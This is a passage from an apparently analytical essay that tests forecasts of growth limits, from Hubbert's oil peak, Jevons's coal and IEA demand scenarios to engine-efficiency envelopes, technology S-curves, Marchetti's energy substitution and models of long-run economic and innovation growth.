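His drawing rule still holds, since nobody can extract more oil than there is. But K is the amount of oil worth extracting, which depends on price and technique and is only a fraction of the oil underground at any time. In 1956 producers recovered about a third of the oil underground. Hubbert knew that this share would grow, but he correctly predicted that improvements over the next 10 or 15 years would come too slowly to move the peak and would mostly soften the decline. His method worked for about as long as K stayed close to his estimate. Americans have now pumped well over 200 billion barrels, more than his larger estimate of the total.

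The forecast would have been wrong even with a better estimate of K. An estimate of 590 billion barrels may prove closer to the truth than 200 billion, but a single bell curve based on it rises steadily until about 2002 and misses the whole decline after 1970.

Forecasts of US oil output in 2026 showed the effect of price. In January, EIA (2026) forecast that output would fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. Then the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and by July the agency was forecasting a rise to 14.2 million, as JPT's *US crude oil output hits new high in 2025* (2026) reports. The geology had not changed, but the average price of US oil had risen from $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in 2026 up to August, according to EIA. Companies in the two largest Permian basins needed an average of $63 and $69 to cover the cost of a new well, so many wells in the more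 expensive basin would lose money at $65, while most are profitable at $84. JPT adds that EIA expected shale wells to become more productive.

Hubbert later tried to estimate K from production data instead of guessing it. If cumulative output follows a logistic curve, its annual percentage growth, P/Q, falls in a straight line as Q rises, and extending that line to zero gives K. Oil & Gas Journal points out that such estimates depend on the assumed model. US data no longer fit it, as P/Q has roughly doubled since 2008 instead of falling. At best, the method can measure the wave of production already under way, because production data don't reflect techniques that nobody has used yet.

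Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and a peak around 2000, at two and a half times 1956 output. He more than doubled an earlier estimate for the Middle East, from 155 to 375 billion barrels, and called the result a rough order of magnitude. World demand reached 102 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Mint's *India to drive global oil demand growth* (2026). At that rate, the world would use up Hubbert's 1,250 billion barrels in about 34 years.

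### British coal and the Olduvai theory

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). Britain had mined about 84 million tons in 1861, and Jevons estimated that output was growing by 3.5% a year. At that rate, yearly output would reach 2.6 billion tons after a century, and Britain would mine more than 100 billion tons in total between 1861 and 1970. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had only about 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

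Jevons concluded that Britain's growth would have to stop long before its coal could run out, because deeper mines would make coal more expensive and industry would move to countries where it was cheaper. He also thought petroleum was too scarce to replace coal.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, 48 years after Jevons's book came out. Jevons was right that growth would end, but if output had grown at 3.5% a year, it would have reached about 500 million tons by 1913. And if Hull's 83 billion tons had been the upper limit (K) of a logistic curve, output would have peaked after Britain had mined half of it, about 42 billion tons, but Britain mined less than 9 billion between 1861 and 1913.

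British coal production peaked with most of the coal still in the ground. Costs rose as miners turned to thinner and deeper seams, as Jevons expected. But foreign customers also found other suppliers after the First World War, ships switched from coal to oil, and natural gas later replaced coal in homes and power stations. The last deep coal mine in Britain closed in 2015, with far more coal left underground than Britain had ever mined.

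The American electrical engineer Richard Duncan made a more extreme forecast. In *The Olduvai Theory* (Duncan, 2005), he predicted that industrial civilisation would last about 100 years and that people would then return to farming at a pre-industrial level. He counted from 1930, when world energy production per person first reached 30% of its maximum, to around 2030, when he expected it to fall back to 30%. He named the theory after a gorge in Tanzania famous for its early stone tools.

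Duncan's account of the past was reasonable. By his figures, energy per person grew by 3.7% a year from 1945 to 1970, by 1.7% a year in the 1970s, and not at all from 1979 to 2003. He predicted that it would go over a "cliff" around 2008. He thought countries would fail to raise the $15 trillion the energy industry was expected to need by 2030, most of it for electricity, and that power grids would shut down permanently, one after another. He also predicted that world population would peak at 6.9 billion in 2015 and fall to 2 billion by 2050.

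None of this happened. If the decline Duncan forecast, from a plateau in 2008 to 30% of the maximum in 2030, followed a straight line, it would have reached less than half the maximum by 2025. The world used more than 600 EJ that year, or about 72 GJ for each of its 8.3 billion people, compared with roughly 66 GJ per person in 1973. Oil prices did reach a record in 2008, but oil companies responded by drilling for shale oil.

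The theory is weak where it moves from a plateau to a collapse. Duncan considered three futures that Hubbert had sketched: a high level of energy use per person that lasts indefinitely, an orderly decline to a middling level, and a collapse. He claimed that the data up to 2003 ruled out the first, but those data showed 24 years of steady energy use per person, which is consistent with the start of a lasting plateau. His case for a collapse rested on assumptions about oil, investment and power grids that the flat curve did not support.

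### Peaks in supply and peaks in demand

On a chart of output, a peak caused by scarcity can look the same as one caused by falling demand, but prices help to distinguish them. Scarcity reduces output even though prices are high, whereas falling demand weakens prices and leads producers to leave usable deposits in the ground. Hubbert's halfway rule cannot predict a demand peak, because K is then the total amount people will ever want to buy, which geological surveys cannot measure.

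A shortage can also cause a lasting drop in demand if high prices drive buyers to alternatives. This may be happening to oil now. TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that world oil demand will fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, its first fall since 2020. The cause is the Hormuz crisis, which at its worst cut supply by 16 million barrels a day. The crisis doesn't mean that oil is running out, and demand may recover if shipping does. But if 2025 turns out to be the all-time peak, both supply and demand will have contributed to it.

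The IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* is the usual reference for demand peaks. It contains several scenarios based on different government policies. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* states that none of these scenarios is a forecast. The table gives world oil demand in each scenario, in millions of barrels a day.

| Scenario | What it assumes | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
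| Current Policies (2025 edition) | Only policies already in force | 105 | 113 |
| Stated Policies (2026 edition) | Also policies that governments have firmly developed | just over 101 | |
| Additional Response (2026 edition) | A stronger response to the Hormuz crisis | 97 | 85 |
| Net Zero (2026 edition) | Whatever would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 | about 68 | about 23 |

The first row comes from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025), and the next two come from Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). The Net Zero row is calculated by applying the yearly declines in Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), which are 4% for ten years and then 7%, to 2025 demand.

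In the 2024 edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook, oil demand peaked before 2030 in every scenario. The 2025 edition kept the peak in its Stated Policies scenario, at 102 million barrels a day in 2030, according to Gas Outlook. It also brought back the Current Policies scenario, which the IEA had dropped after 2019 and in which oil demand keeps rising until 2050. Carbon Brief attributes the scenario's return to pressure from the Trump administration. Many commentators thought the IEA had withdrawn its earlier forecast of a peak, but AGSI, a think tank on the Gulf states, rejects that reading because the forecast came from Stated Policies.

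The Stated Policies scenario changed in 2025, though by less than the headlines implied. Carbon Brief reports that the new version has coal use about 6% higher in the near term, oil declining more slowly after its peak, and gas levelling off at a higher level. Semafor's *Fossil fuel use could peak by 2030* (2025) attributes the later fossil fuel peak mainly to new priorities in the United States.

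The 2026 edition, published in November, changed the main scenarios little despite the Hormuz crisis, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. In Stated Policies, coal and oil still peak around 2030, followed by gas. Oil demand is closer to a plateau than a peak, going from 102 million barrels a day in 2025 to just over 101 million in 2035. Demand in Current Policies is only about 4% higher in 2035, so whether oil peaks at all depends on small differences in policy.

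The new Additional Response case assumes that importing countries respond to the crisis by permanently buying less oil. Demand in 2035 is 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in Stated Policies, and by 2050 it has fallen by a sixth from its 2025 level. Electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a day.

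## How new technologies replace those that have reached their limits

Oil use may peak long before the oil runs out, because drivers switch to electric cars. Similarly, a limit on one technology need not limit how well its job can be done. If a better technology takes over each time the old one levels off, overall performance can keep rising along a path called the envelope. Heat engines, which turn heat into motion, provide one of the longest records of this pattern, covering just over 300 years.

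### Engine efficiency and the Carnot limit

An engine's efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that it turns into work. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines, was about 0.5% efficient. It filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed in cold water to condense the steam, so that the outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Each spray also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next steam went into warming it again. James Watt raised efficiency to about 3% by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot.

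In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that temperature limits what any such engine can do. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂ has a maximum efficiency of

1 − T₂/T₁

with both temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Newcomen and Watt used steam at about 100°C, or 373 K. With cooling water at 30°C, or 303 K, even a perfect engine could reach only 1 − 303/373 = 19%. Going further took hotter steam, and therefore boilers that could withstand higher pressure.

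The table gives rounded efficiencies for the best engines of each period. The limits assume cooling to 30°C.

| Engine | Efficiency (%) | Highest temperature (°C) | Carnot limit (%) | Growth in efficiency since previous row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1712 | 0.5 | 100 | 19 | |
| Watt, about 1780 | 3 | 100 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Piston steam engines, about 1900 | 20 | 200 | 36 | 1.6 |
| Steam turbines, about 1960 | 40 | 565 | 64 | 1.2 |
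| Combined-cycle gas plants, today | 58 | 1,600 | 84 | 0.6 |

A combined-cycle plant has a gas turbine and a steam turbine. Burning gas drives the gas turbine directly, and the exhaust is hot enough to boil water for the steam turbine. If the gas turbine turns 42% of the heat into work and the steam turbine turns 38% of the remaining 58% into work, the plant reaches 64%, which is about the record that manufacturers quote. Manufacturers' figures exclude the heat that escapes as water vapour. The table includes it, as American statistics do, which lowers the figure to 58%.

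Steam power stations improved quickly until about 1960 and then hardly at all. The average American fossil-fuel plant had an efficiency of about 24% in 1950, 32% in 1960 and 33% in 1990. By 2017 the average had risen to 37%, based on EIA's figure of 9,213 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Most of that increase came from combined-cycle gas plants.

The laws of physics allowed more efficient steam plants. Steam at 665°C instead of 565°C would raise the Carnot limit from 64% to 68%. But ordinary boiler steels weaken quickly above about 600°C, and the nickel alloys that can replace them are expensive. The Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which opened around 1960, was built for steam at about 650°C, but its owners soon lowered the temperature because of problems with the materials. Some later coal plants in Europe and Japan were more efficient than Eddystone, but only by a few percentage points. The practical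 limit on efficiency depended on what people would pay, as does the amount of oil worth extracting.

A successor did raise the ceiling, but the figures in the last column of the table decline from top to bottom. From Newcomen's engine to the present, efficiency grew 116-fold, or 1.5% a year, a little less than the 2% that Hall attributed to efficiency in the Henry Adams curve. Another 36 years of 1.5% growth would take efficiency past 100%, which is impossible. Measured in percentage points, the gains were largest between 1900 and 1960, at a third of a point per year. The envelope of engine efficiency therefore looks like an S-curve itself.

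### Does each technology follow its own S-curve?

The management consultant Richard Foster popularized the idea of successive S-curves in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had put into it, rather than time. Early effort brings little progress because researchers are still learning the basics. Then progress speeds up, and finally each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The next technology starts on a separate curve, often below the old one, so an established company that compares the two sees no reason to switch. According to Foster, such companies keep spending on small improvements to the old technology until a newcomer overtakes them. In tyre cord, for example, DuPont stayed with nylon while Celanese won the market with polyester.

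If engineers lose interest in a technology, its performance levels off over time even when it is nowhere near its limit. People who plot performance against time instead of effort can mistake this plateau for the limit.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested Foster's account on disk drives in two 1992 papers, the first of which dealt with components. Some drive makers gave up on ferrite recording heads early because they thought the technology was nearly exhausted, while others kept working on it and reached much higher recording densities. Progress flattened for the first group partly because they acted on their own forecast. Established companies also led the change to newer components, contrary to what Foster's theory suggests.

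The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers did have an advantage in architectural innovation, or putting components together in a new way. Smaller drives are the main example. Each new size was worse than the one before by the usual measure, capacity, but it suited new buyers, such as makers of desktop computers, who cared more about size. It improved in that market until it was good enough for the old one as well. A chart of capacity would show the overtaking but not why anyone bought the smaller drive in the first place.

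Both of Christensen's papers concern a single industry. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked at 14 technologies in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). These came from four markets:

- computer memory (magnetic, optical and magneto-optical)
- monitors (cathode-ray tube, liquid crystal, plasma and organic LED)
- printers (dot matrix, inkjet, laser and thermal)
- data transfer (copper wire, optical fibre and wireless)

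For each technology, they recorded the best performance available each year, using a measure that mattered to buyers, such as print resolution or transmission speed, and checked whether it followed an S-curve. Most technologies didn't. Performance often stayed the same for years, jumped, and then stayed the same again. New technologies didn't always start out worse than old ones, and the performance curves of some pairs crossed more than once or never crossed.

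Some of the steps may come from measuring progress by the products on sale. Companies release products in generations, so even smooth progress in the laboratory would reach the market in jumps. These jumps still make it harder to forecast from product data. If a technology's performance has been flat for five years, a forecaster can't tell from the curve so far whether it has reached its limit or is about to jump.

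In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) used these findings to build a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which estimates the size of the jumps and the length of the waits between them. They compared it with eight other models, including Moore's law and the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve. Step And Wait did well in all six markets they studied, from lighting to car batteries, while the other models did well in only some.

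### The Fisher-Pry formula

Shares of a market follow S-curves much more closely than performance does. Around 1970, John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric proposed that once a new product has won a few percent of a market from an old one, its share f follows a logistic curve to completion:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the year in which the new product reaches half the market, and c sets the speed. This is the logistic curve with its ceiling at 100%. Rearranging it gives

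ln(f / (1 − f)) = c(t − t₀)

so a chart of the left-hand side against time should be a straight line.

This shape follows if sales of both products grow exponentially and the new product's growth rate is higher by a constant c. The ratio of new sales to old, f/(1 − f), then grows exponentially at rate c, which is the formula above. Neither product has to be near a limit, and sales of the old one can keep rising while its share falls towards zero.

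Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, gave an economic reason why the difference might be constant. If each technology must pay for its own expansion out of its earnings, the cheaper one can expand faster, and short-term changes in costs average out. He also reports Fisher and Pry's results for 17 substitutions. They described each by its takeover time, the years it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market, which equals 4.4/c. Some examples:

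| Substitution | Takeover time (years) | Year of half the market |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |

The two steel rows show consecutive substitutions. The open-hearth furnace took four decades to displace the Bessemer process and then lost its own market in about one decade, so the speed of one substitution is a poor predictor of the speed of the next.

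Fisher and Pry's forecast of 1981 for cars failed, and car bodies are still mostly metal. According to Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Fisher and Pry had warned that a substitution might stop short if part of the market was "locked". Early data on a substitution's speed cannot show how much of the market is locked.

### Marchetti's energy forecasts

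The physicist Cesare Marchetti applied Fisher and Pry's formula to energy, treating wood, coal, oil and gas as competing products. The formula covered only two competitors, so *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) added a rule for more. New sources gain market share along a logistic curve, and old ones lose it the same way. At any given time, the oldest source that is still growing instead gets whatever share the others leave, so its share passes from growth to decline without following a logistic curve.

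They fitted this model to about 300 cases in 30 countries, regions and parts of the energy industry, and reported a good fit every time. Worldwide, a new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of energy use. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Wars and depressions changed total energy use but had little effect on the path of each source's share.

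They also ran a hindcast, a test in which a method uses only data up to a past date. Using only world data from 1900 to 1920, the model predicted the 1970 market shares well. Its largest error was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920. But they had already seen the later substitutions when they designed the rule for several competitors, which made the test easier.

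Their forecasts for the following 50 years were a rapid end to coal, a large role for gas and a negligible one for solar energy. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared the forecast shares of world energy with the actual ones at the end of the century:

| Source | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10 | about 25 |
| Oil | 25 | 37 |
| Natural gas | 52 | about 25 |

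Coal then gained share. By 2008 it supplied nearly 29% of the world's commercial energy and gas 24%, according to Vaclav Smil's *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion*. If coal's share had kept falling at the rate the model assumed, it would have been about 3% in 2025. It was still more than a quarter, and coal use was at a record in both tons and joules. Some national forecasts were worse. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected oil to virtually disappear from West Germany's energy supply by 2000, but that year it provided nearly 40% of the reunited country's energy.

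The model had fitted more than a century of data but failed within two decades of publication. Smil, whom Devezas and colleagues quote, thinks that events after 1973 changed the system itself, so that shares stopped moving. Rising oil prices made coal attractive again for power stations, nuclear construction stalled, and China later industrialised on coal. Modis sees the first deviations in coal and gas in the mid-1960s, before the oil crises. He writes that supporters of the model generally dismissed them as temporary.

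The model's defenders have tried to fix it. Devezas and colleagues combine oil and gas into one source and count efficiency as another. If the world gets 1.5 times as much output from each unit of energy as before, a fuel with 45% of the market is counted as having only 30%, and the other 15 percentage points are counted as efficiency. Modis rejects this approach because it relies on estimates of world economic output. He instead combines coal with oil, since both pollute heavily, and finds straight lines from 1965 on.

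These revisions are weak evidence for logistic substitution. One groups oil with gas and the other groups it with coal, and someone who can choose the groups after seeing the data can probably find some that give straight lines. We can also begin to check the forecast from Modis's version, in which energy from coal and oil together falls from 337 EJ in 2022 to 332 EJ in 2025. Both fuels instead set records in 2025.

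### What an exponential envelope requires

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that successive S-curves can add up to exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he charted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy from 1900 onward, across five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that as each technology's progress slowed, pressure grew to find a replacement, and the overall trend remained exponential. The doubling time also shrank, from three years early in the century to one year by the end.

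The S-shape of the parts does nothing to make the envelope exponential. What matters is how much each generation raises the ceiling and how long the next one takes to arrive. If every generation raises the ceiling tenfold and a new one comes every ten years, the envelope grows by a factor of 10^(1/10) = 1.26, or 26% a year. Changing only the intervals changes the shape completely:

| Intervals between tenfold generations (years) | Years for a 10,000-fold rise | Growth in the last interval (% a year) |
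|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 26 |
| 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | 81 | 7 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19 | 531 |

In the last row, each interval is half the previous one, so infinitely many generations would arrive before year 20. This is hyperbolic growth, which, like von Foerster's population curve, would reach infinity at a finite date, which is impossible. Smaller improvements slow the envelope's growth, as longer waits do. If generations come every ten years but each only doubles the ceiling, the envelope grows 7% a year.

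For a century, computing came close to the first row or did better, but engines did not. Watt's engine was six times as efficient as Newcomen's, while combined-cycle plants are only about one and a half times as efficient as the steam plants of 1960. Several generations of new technology raised the airspeed record, but then no successor followed. The pressure to find a replacement that Kurzweil describes existed for engines and aircraft too, so pressure alone doesn't produce one.

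In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a sigmoid to METR's data and also consider what happens if the number of technologies is fixed, assuming that their effects multiply. The efficiencies of a steam power station's parts multiply in this way. If the boiler passes on 90% of the fuel's heat, the steam cycle turns 46% of that into motion and the generator turns 98% of the motion into electricity, the station's overall efficiency is 0.90 × 0.46 × 0.98, or about 41%. Only the steam cycle can still improve much, because the boiler and the generator are already close to 100%.

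Their theorem concerns a product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time and α is the spacing, which must be at least 2. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' percentage growth rates. Each factor grows at a rate of 1 − σ, which is close to 1 before its inflection point and close to 0 after it. So the product's growth rate is roughly the number of factors that have not yet reached their inflection points. It starts at k, steps down to k − 1 after the first inflection point, and continues down to zero.

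Suppose there are four technologies, each growing at 10% a year at first, with inflection points in years 40, 80, 120 and 160. The product grows at 40% a year at the start, 30% in year 60, 20% in year 100, 10% in year 140 and about 1% in year 180. Between the first and last inflection points, Ge and colleagues approximate the level as

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

which has a growth rate of k − x/α, a falling straight line. They prove that after the last inflection point f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple from then on. The path can pass for an exponential over a short period, but on a logarithmic chart it bends downwards throughout the middle phase.

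The theorem leaves out how technologies begin. In the example, the fourth technology contributes its full 10% a year from year 0, even though its inflection point is 160 years away. In reality, gas turbines contributed nothing in Newcomen's time because they hadn't been developed yet. For AI data, Ge and colleagues use a different formula, in which a missing technology multiplies capability by 1, leaving it unchanged. Under that formula, each new technology brings a burst of growth that then fades. If equal bursts kept arriving at a steady rate, they would produce the exponential growth Kurzweil describes.

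Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplicative assumption still needs testing. It can fail, as it does in combined-cycle power plants, where the fractions of heat wasted by each engine multiply. The gas turbine leaves 58% of the heat unused and the steam turbine leaves 62% of that, so the plant wastes 36%. A third engine that used a tenth of the remaining heat would raise the plant's efficiency by less than 4 percentage points.

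Kurzweil's envelope and the theorem use the same arithmetic but differ on whether new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs have been common in AI over the past decade but see no guarantee that they will continue. The assumption of a steady supply of successors is empirical and may hold in some fields but not others.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic state that their substitution model cannot predict the introduction of a new technology, but it implies that successors in slow markets are visible long before they take a large share. If an energy source takes 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, it has only about 9% after the first 50 years. At the rate the basic oxygen furnace spread, the same rise would take 11 years.

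Identifying a possible successor to a technology is easier than knowing whether it will replace it. In 1960, an engineer looking for a successor to the steam turbine could have chosen the gas turbine, which had generated electricity in the Swiss town of Neuchâtel since 1939. But that machine was only about 17% efficient, less than half the efficiency of the best steam plants of 1960.

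## Whether human capability as a whole is levelling off

An engineer in 1960 could not be sure which engine would replace the steam turbine. Several researchers avoid this problem by measuring human capability as a whole rather than individual technologies. If new technologies keep replacing old ones in enough fields, overall capability should keep growing even when some technologies stall.

People disagree about what to measure. Economists use the value of everything the world produces, or productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital that went into it. Others count inventions or turning points in history. The conclusions range from explosive growth ahead to a peak in 1873.

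### World output over thousands of years

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He used 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. His preferred model combines an old mode of growth, x, with a new one, y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

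where a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A higher value makes the change sharper, and a value near zero spreads it over a long time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it overtakes the previous mode | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | at least 590-fold |

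The best value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and 0.09 for that of industry. If another jump of similar size followed, world output would double every one to two weeks.

Hanson says his results only "weakly" suggest such a jump. The history contains very few jumps, and the hunting mode is based largely on two population estimates, of ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. For most of the record, "world output" is calculated from population, on the assumption that income per person hardly changed.

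The model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. It implies growth of 5% to 6% a year from 2000 to 2020, as industry gradually took over, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single hyperbolic curve to world output since 10,000 BC. His starting point is the equation that von Foerster used for population, which for output y says

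percentage growth = s × y^B

He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. He then adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years. Even with these shocks, output in the model is practically certain to explode to infinity, with 2047 as the median date.

Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the economy could grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

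The curve seems to fit history extremely well, and in fact a little too well. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts from earlier data, but only a fifth should fall there if the model has the right amount of randomness. Perhaps the early figures are smoother than history was, because historians had to fill the gaps between a few estimates.

Recent growth fits a hyperbolic curve less well. On such a curve, the growth rate in year t is 1/(B(T − t)), where T is the year output becomes infinite. With Roodman's B and T = 2047, and leaving out the shocks, growth should have risen from 3.9% a year in 2000 to 6.5% in 2019. Output should have grown 2.6-fold over those years, but it only doubled.

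Korotayev finds in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that, until the 1970s, world population followed a hyperbola and world output followed roughly the square of a hyperbola. Both patterns came from a feedback loop between population and technology, which weakened when birth rates fell. Output could still grow, but that growth no longer brought a proportional increase in the number of potential inventors.

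The failure since the 1970s doesn't show that growth will now stay steady. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and many economists treat such a rate as normal. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce a constant rate only if the modeller puts one in. He thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration, or a transition to slower-than-exponential growth.

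### Productivity that rises in equal steps

The economist Thomas Philippon thinks that growth has been slower than exponential all along. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, looks at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. If Y is output, C is capital and L is hours worked, then TFP is

A = Y / (C^α L^(1−α))

where α, the weight given to capital, is about 0.3. Set at 1 in 1947, American TFP has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first. By 1987, TFP had nearly doubled, so the same step was only 1.2%, and by 2019 it was 0.9%. Growth that stayed at 2.45% would have taken TFP to 5.7 in 2019, twice as high as the straight line does.

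Philippon tests the two models by imagining two forecasters in 1983. Both have TFP data since 1947, but one extends it as an exponential and the other as a straight line. Both curves fit the data up to 1983 about equally well. From 1984 to 2019, actual TFP stayed near the straight line and fell far below the exponential. In data for 23 countries since 1890, ten-year forecasts from the exponential model have errors 30% to 60% larger than those from the linear model.

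Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare the models more formally. They start in 1890 by strongly favouring exponential growth, then update the probabilities each year according to how well each model had forecast TFP ten years ahead. The data up to 1960 are inconclusive, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model is close to 1. The test compares only these two models. It rejects steady exponential growth, but Jones and colleagues accept that they could not rule out a path that curves upwards more gently.

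Living standards grow faster than TFP in this account. As productivity rises, businesses find it worthwhile to buy more equipment, and output per hour becomes proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or about A^1.4. Doubling TFP raises output per hour 2.7-fold. Incomes rise by a larger amount each year, even though their percentage growth falls towards zero.

The steps haven't always been the same size. Philippon finds breaks in the late seventeenth century, around 1830 and around 1930, and links the last to electricity. In the estimates by Jones and colleagues, the yearly step was about 0.02 times the 1890 level until the 1930s and 0.07 times that level by 1950. If the step grew by the same factor once a century, productivity would grow by about 1.3% a year in the long run, and its path would look exponential over a long enough period. The straight line is a good forecast until the next break, which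 the model can't predict.

### Counting inventions and milestones

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, measured the rate of invention using 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number in each year by world population and fitted a bell curve, which peaked in 1873. By his calculation, technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. As a check, he showed that US patents per resident peaked in 1916.

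Huebner's limit on total innovation comes from the curve he chose. A bell curve that falls to zero has a finite area beneath it, so the innovations it predicts always add up to a finite total. He found that this curve fitted better than endless exponential growth in innovations per person. But he did not test whether innovation per person had settled at a steady rate, in which case the total would have no limit.

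Huebner's result also depends on dividing by world population. He says the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but world population grew even faster, by a factor of 3.8. Much of that growth was in poor countries where few people had the chance to become inventors. US patents per head avoid this problem, but they recovered after he says the decline had begun. They had fallen to half their peak by 1985 and were back at 75% by 1999 (Reason 2005).

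In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, up to 1999. In their data, American innovations per head have risen steadily for two centuries, with no peak in 1916. Britain's rate has stagnated since the First Industrial Revolution, and the French and German rates have declined since the Second World War, so someone who looked only at Europe might well agree with Huebner.

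Wikipedia's editors have their own biases, probably including a greater interest in recent inventions. Huebner's source has oddities too, such as 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Neither list is enough to establish how innovative people were in 1873.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who also revised Marchetti's energy forecasts, uses far fewer events. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, divides the history of the universe into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumes that they are all equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Complexity added is then

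ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the gap to the next. He fitted a logistic curve to the accumulated complexity, using the milestone's number instead of the year as the horizontal axis. The curve had reached 50.1% of its ceiling by 1990, which puts the inflection point almost exactly in the present. An exponential fitted nearly as well, but it gave very different forecasts:

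| Milestone | Logistic curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis argued that the logistic curve was right because none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared. After the arrival of ChatGPT and its rivals, his *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted AI as a milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had forecast. He refitted the curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and still found a peak at about the present, but the next milestone after AI moved from 2078 to about 2050.

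When all milestones are treated as equally important, Modis's "complexity" is one divided by the number of years between one milestone and the next, so the result depends on which milestones he lists. He lists the internet in 1995 and then AI in 2023, a gap of 28 years. If he had also listed the smartphone in 2007, the gap after the internet would be 12 years and the internet's complexity would more than double, which could turn a peak into a continued rise.

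Modis tried to limit his own influence by combining several lists, including one from a Nobel laureate in chemistry and Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe. But he compiled another with a colleague and edited one from ChatGPT. Any list made today will probably include recent events that people a thousand years from now would leave out.

Others have drawn opposite conclusions from similar lists. Kurzweil used Modis's 28 milestones as evidence of accelerating progress. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same milestones fit either half a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds a hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2027, but thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point. We can't tell from the milestones which reading is right, because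 the curves separate only after the last one.

### Why progress might take more and more research

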